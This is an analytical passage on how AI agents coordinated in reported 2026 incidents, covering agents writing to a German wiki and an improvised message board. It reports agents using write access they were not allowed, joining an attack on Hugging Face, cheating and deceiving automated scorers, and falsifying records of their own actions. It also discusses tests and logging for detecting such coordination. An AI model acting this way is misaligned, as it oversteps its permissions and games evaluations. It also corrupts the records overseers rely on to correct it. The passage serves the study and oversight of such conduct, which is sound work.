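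Lawyers disagreed about whether this is a gap in the law long before pricing software existed. Donald Turner, who later led the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued in 1962 that a seller that considers rivals' likely reactions is only behaving sensibly. He argued that a court could not order sellers to ignore those reactions without in effect regulating their prices, whereas firms can understand and obey a rule against communication. Richard Posner, later a federal judge, replied in 1969 that buyers suffer the same harm whether or not sellers communicate. In his view, a seller that keeps prices high because it expects others to do the same has in substance accepted an offer.

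Turner's objection about remedies is weaker when software sets prices. A court can't change how a manager thinks about rivals, but it could order a firm to change how its program learns. Banchio and Mantegazza identify one change that would work for the programs they study. In 2018, the economist Joseph Harrington proposed that the law prohibit certain kinds of pricing algorithm, whether or not the firms using them have communicated. This approach would be harder to apply to a language model, which has no short pricing rule that a court could inspect or rewrite.

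Turner's concern about fair warning remains. A firm may buy a pricing agent without knowing that it will keep prices high when it competes with a similar agent. It seems reasonable to hold the firm responsible for what it could have found out by testing. For example, it could run the agent against a copy of itself and then against a seller with a fixed low price. A firm that saw prices stay high only against the copy, and used the agent anyway, could hardly say it had no warning.

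## Reading the records of agents that did communicate

In the summer of 2026, investigators studied two large groups of OpenAI's agents that had left messages for one another. One group used a public wiki, and the other a store of software packages inside OpenAI. Direct coordination is much easier to show from messages than from prices or the timing of sales, but it is still hard to say how much of the agents' behaviour came from the messages and how much from their shared training and tasks.

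### The wiki incident

DSEwiki, a German site for software developers, had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). AI agents then left about 18,000 posts there in roughly six weeks, under more than 3,700 names. The Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, published a report on the posts on 4 September. Willison's *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (2026) gives the main dates.

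| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 May | Agents make test edits on another wiki |
| 24 May | Agents start posting collections of links on DSEwiki |
| 2 June | A human moderator notices and begins cleaning up |
| 16 June | Activity jumps, with about 13,000 edits over the next week |
| 22 June | Activity drops to zero |
| 1–2 July | A last burst of edits, on a different topic |

The agents were answering timed research questions. OpenAI had intended them to read the web but not to write to it.

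Outsiders first had to work out who was running the agents. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that about half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, and that the posts stopped abruptly after visits to the wiki from sources tied to the company. ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* reports that about 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI often uses. This was strong circumstantial evidence, though anyone can choose a name and Azure has many customers. OpenAI then confirmed that its agents had used wikis as message boards, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026).

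The agents had the same operator, so they probably shared training, tools and tasks. Since these common causes could have brought them to the same wiki, the evidence that they coordinated is in what they wrote, not in their presence there.

### What the posts show

Many posts are addressed to other agents. One that Murtuza quotes reads "R3 confirmed, urgent status request for next cohort", where R3 is a round of questions. Another identifies the page to use as the main relay. When the moderator was deleting pages, one agent posted a notice naming a backup page. These posts show that the writers expected readers, but not that anyone read them, so in Lowe and colleagues' terms they are evidence of signalling but not of listening.

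Later posts and answers that use earlier ones are evidence that agents listened to one another. The Nightingale researchers, quoted by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 472*, report that agents asked for answers, pooled their results and used one another's work to cheat on the task. They also describe an agent that gave up some of its own performance to pass information to another that had fallen behind.

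Some repeated answers are weak evidence of contact. Two agents that look up the same wage figure in a public database will post the same number even if neither has seen the other's post. A repeated mistake is better evidence, but models often make the same mistakes independently. An arbitrary label that one agent made up and another repeated would be more convincing, provided the label was too unusual for two copies of a model to both invent. It would work like the random bit in the earlier test.

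The public dataset also links 62 edits to particular deletions by the moderator. In each edit, an agent recreated the deleted page. The edits carry 53 different names, which suggests that many agents were restoring pages. However, we can't tell from the names alone whether an agent was restoring someone else's page or its own under a new name.

The investigators rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, which shows what agents wrote. The public data don't show which agent read which page, and they don't include the agents' prompts, reasoning or other inputs, which only OpenAI would have had. The investigators couldn't tell whether the task was part of the agents' training or a test. They could therefore show that agents exchanged information, but not how often a given post changed what another agent did.

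### A test that could give only one answer

Murtuza applied the name-shuffling test described earlier to the public dataset of 14,591 edits. The test counted cross-agent pairs, meaning two edits that different authors made to the same page within 24 hours. If agents were working together on pages, the real data should contain more of these pairs than the shuffled data.

The first result, a p-value of about 0.0005, was not reliable evidence for this because the program had used the real names to select only pairs with two different authors. All 2,286,667 pairs were therefore cross-agent before the test began.

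A small example shows why this guarantees a positive result. Suppose agent A edits a page twice in a day, and agents B and C edit it once each. The four edits form six pairs, five of which have different authors. If the program keeps only those five, its count of pairs with different authors is five out of five. Shuffling the names assigns A two of the four edits at random, and five times out of six these form one of the pairs the program kept. The count then falls to four. Otherwise it stays at five, so shuffling can never raise it.

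The test gave a p-value of 1/2,001, or 0.0005, the smallest possible with 2,000 shuffles. It would have given the same result for almost any busy wiki on which some people edited more than once. Murtuza discovered the error because the number of cross-agent pairs equaled the total number of pairs.

### What the corrected test can detect

The corrected test selects pairs without using the names. It also excludes eight general pages that many visitors edit, such as the front page, and any agent with fewer than five edits. Of the remaining 27,162 pairs, 24,052 (88.6%) had two different authors, fewer than in any of the 2,000 shuffles. Agents returned more often than chance would predict to pages they had just edited, so the significant result was in the opposite direction.

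Yet 31.6% of all the edits Murtuza analysed contained language typical of passing on messages, such as "relay", "cohort" or a round number. Both findings can be true, because an agent that builds up a long page of links over several edits produces many same-author pairs, even if the page is for others to read.

The 31.6% figure also needs care because it depends on a word list. An initial search for ordinary words such as "message" and "reply" found only 33 edits, so Murtuza rebuilt the list from words the agents actually used, which raised the count to 4,320. All 132 of the edits checked contained at least one of the strongest terms, but this doesn't show that another agent read them. About 73% of edits with this vocabulary followed a different agent's edit to the same page within a day, compared with about 57% of other edits. Some may have been replies, but agents may also have used this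 language more on busy pages.

The test had very little room to detect coordination, because almost any random pair of edits will have two different authors. It covered 6,467 edits by 606 agents. If the agents had all been equally active, each would have made about 11 edits, and the probability that two random edits had the same author would be

$$\frac{10.7-1}{6{,}467-1}\approx 0.0015$$

The shuffled data would then contain only about 40 same-author pairs out of 27,162. Even if coordination eliminated all of them, the cross-agent share would rise only from 99.85% to 100%. An agent that edits one page five times in a day adds ten same-author pairs, so four such agents could offset that entire rise. The agents were not equally active, so the number of pairs expected by chance is somewhat higher. Murtuza also warns that the test has limited power with so many agents.

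The result also depends on which pages are included. Adding the eight general pages raises the number of pairs from 27,162 to 556,513, because the number of possible pairs grows with roughly the square of the number of edits. The front page had 2,327 edits under 342 names. Eight pages out of 2,655 would supply 95% of the pairs, so the result would mostly describe those pages. Murtuza left the eight pages out of this test but kept them in the analysis of what agents wrote, because the front page was one of the places where agents communicated most.

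Even a positive result would not have shown direct coordination. Suppose 50 agents receive the same question at noon, and each writes its answer on a page named after the question. The page soon has 1,225 pairs of edits by different authors, even if no agent has read the page. The shared task determines the timing, and the shared model makes the agents likely to choose the same page name. Shuffling only among agents working on the same question at the same time would remove much of this effect, but the public data don't reliably identify those agents.

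The agents chose their own names, which creates a further problem. An agent that changes its name looks like several agents. Several copies of a model might also choose the same name, such as "OpenAIResearcher", and messages between them would then look like one agent returning to its own page. Some of the excess same-author pairs could therefore be contact between different agents. The partial network addresses in the dataset can't resolve this because only five of them are distinct.

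Murtuza also compared activity on pages in the week before and the week after the moderator deleted them. On average, a page had 0.6 fewer edits afterwards, with a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁰⁷. The deletions resemble a natural experiment in closing a channel, but the moderator often deleted pages that agents had just been editing, and activity on such pages would probably have fallen anyway. For deletions after 15 June, the following week also includes the day when all activity stopped.

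### The July message board

The second group left much fuller records. In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from a cybersecurity test and meant to keep them isolated. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of them had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 joined the board's largest project, an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, but relied heavily on AI agents to read them.

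| Time in July 2026 | Activity on the board |
|---|---|
| Evening of 8 July | An agent posts the first message, a request for help |
| Three hours later | 53 agents have posted 1,188 messages |
| Six hours after the first message | 76 agents have posted 1,953 messages |
| 10 and 11 July | Many more agents join as OpenAI launches new sets |
| 11 July | The share of the board's agents in the attack rises from about 20% to over 90% |

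The rise on 11 July began after one agent posted a breakthrough and another reproduced it. Agents that found the board during this period joined the attack soon afterwards. They had started at different times and had different tasks, so the sudden change is hard to explain without the board. Some also wrote down why they joined. One agent noted the breakthrough, judged it more important than its current project and switched.

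A handover between two agents with the same task is even clearer evidence of direct coordination, because the transcript shows a message, its receipt and a change in the receiver's plans. The newer agent asked for notes, and the older one sent a file. After reading it, the newer agent wrote that it did not need to inspect a piece of software because its predecessor had already done so.

The timing alone is weaker evidence than it seems, because there is no comparison group. OpenAI selected most of the transcripts by searching for agents that used the board, so the transcripts can't show how many of the other agents tried something similar on their own.

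Some of the agents' shared habits apparently arose independently. On 9 July, one agent created a mailbox where others could leave it messages. About five hours later, a second agent did the same. In its reasoning, it described the mailbox as a new convention that would solve a problem with the crowded main list, and Wijk and colleagues believe it had not copied the first agent. The next day, a third agent inspected an existing mailbox, noted the "new convention" and made its own a few minutes later. A record of the mailboxes alone would show only three agents doing the same thing in sequence. The transcripts suggest that the second agent had the same idea as the first because it faced the same problem, and they show that the third copied what it saw.

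The agents themselves could get this wrong. The agent that started the board later concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time, apparently without realising that its own messages had inspired them.

### How shared training may have helped agents coordinate

It is unclear how so many agents found the same small wiki. Willison suggests that training may have rewarded earlier agents for using it, so that later ones already knew where to look, but OpenAI has not confirmed this. Another possibility is that the agents looked for the same kinds of site because they reasoned in similar ways.

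The investigators' own search gives this second idea some support. They asked Kimi K3, a model from a different developer, what kinds of websites an agent might be able to write to. Its suggestions included early wikis, and when they asked for examples, its second wiki example was the software family that DSEwiki appears to belong to. An agent might therefore think of such a site without having seen it in training. But this was a single set of answers, and it doesn't explain why the agents settled on one particular wiki.

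Agents also posted on other sites. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes close to 30 edits on a school chemistry wiki and, on text-sharing sites, more than 100 messages about a question on Iowa cancer statistics. *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (Axios, 2026) reports likely activity on at least 14 sites, most with a handful of posts. One explanation is that similar agents tried many similar sites, and that DSEwiki grew because later agents could see that others were already using it.

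Volunteers found some of these sites by searching for odd names and phrases that the agents reused. This is a sensible way to find candidates, but copies of a model may use the same phrases without contact. A shared phrase can therefore suggest that two sets of posts came from similar agents, but not that those agents belonged to one coordinated group.

*More than Independent* (2026) tested how similarity and contact combine by giving copies of one model a shared wiki. The wiki had no search function, page list or record of recent changes, so copies could not look up where others had written. The experiment distinguished salience, how much certain pages stand out to every copy, from precedent, the effect of seeing what other copies have done. Salience, measured with two copies, predicted how often groups of up to 16 would use forbidden answers from one another, and precedent raised that rate.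 This is direct evidence that similarity can help copies find each other and that contact can then reinforce their behaviour, but it doesn't show how much each contributed on DSEwiki.

Shared training may also have made the agents inclined to help one another. On the July board, many agents shared discoveries that did nothing for their own tasks, and some risked failing their tasks to get information for the others. An OpenAI researcher told Wijk and colleagues that agents had been trained to collaborate in some cases, which could explain this behavior. Wijk and colleagues did not test the explanation because it was outside their scope.

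The agents' tasks were another common cause. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way, and believed they needed to deceive the same automated scorer. An AI classifier found that, of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 21 mentioned helping others. An agent could give more than one reason, and the investigators did not check the classifications in detail. The figures suggest that a shared goal may have mattered more than a general wish to help.

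Shared training does not make every copy of a model respond in the same way. Clark describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on the same mathematics problems. One found a way to cheat, and the method spread through a shared library within half an hour. Fourteen agents cheated, 24 objected, and the other 62 never learned of the method. All 100 ran the same model and had the same rule against cheating, so differences in what they saw and when must explain part of the result, along with chance.

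Wijk and colleagues saw agents immediately understand posts that seemed to contain too little context, and suggest that this was because the agents were similar models with similar tasks. If so, shared training helped the agents communicate. Replacing some of them with a different model might reduce coordination even if the channel stayed open, but nobody has tested this on the July agents.

### The records an operator needs

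An operator, unlike an outside investigator, can decide in advance what to record. The following records would be enough to tell most of these explanations apart.

| Record | What it allows an investigator to do |
|---|---|
| An identity for each agent, assigned by the operator | Tell one agent with several names from several agents with one name |
| Model version, prompt, inputs, tool outputs and random seeds | List the common causes and rerun the agent in isolation |
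| Everything each agent reads, including the exact text | Check what an agent had seen before it acted |
| Everything each agent writes or does, with times from one clock | Put messages and actions in order |
| The same logs for agents that never used the channel | Compare behaviour with and without contact |
| Dates of outages, updates and changes to channels | Use natural experiments |

The July transcripts lacked times for individual actions, so Wijk and colleagues estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. In a test on known times, the median error was about 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. An error that large can reverse the apparent order of a message and the action it supposedly caused.

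They also checked whether their logs were complete. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agent action that wrote each one. They found it for 93 and identified the likely agent for six more. By contrast, an earlier set of about 285 transcripts had covered only about 30% of the activity related to the attack. An investigator working from that set could easily have attributed an idea to the wrong agent because the transcript of the agent that first posted it was missing.

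An operator has to store the logs where agents can't change them. Agents falsified part of the record of their own actions in at least 96 of the July transcripts, about 7%. The investigators found that these cases were small tests, but could not rule out others. Agents' written reasoning also helps in these investigations, but it may not show everything that influenced an action, so it can't replace a record of what each agent read.

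Finally, the operator should keep the model in a form that investigators can run securely. After the July incident, OpenAI deactivated the main model and restricted access to it. That was a reasonable precaution, but it meant the investigators could not measure an isolated baseline.
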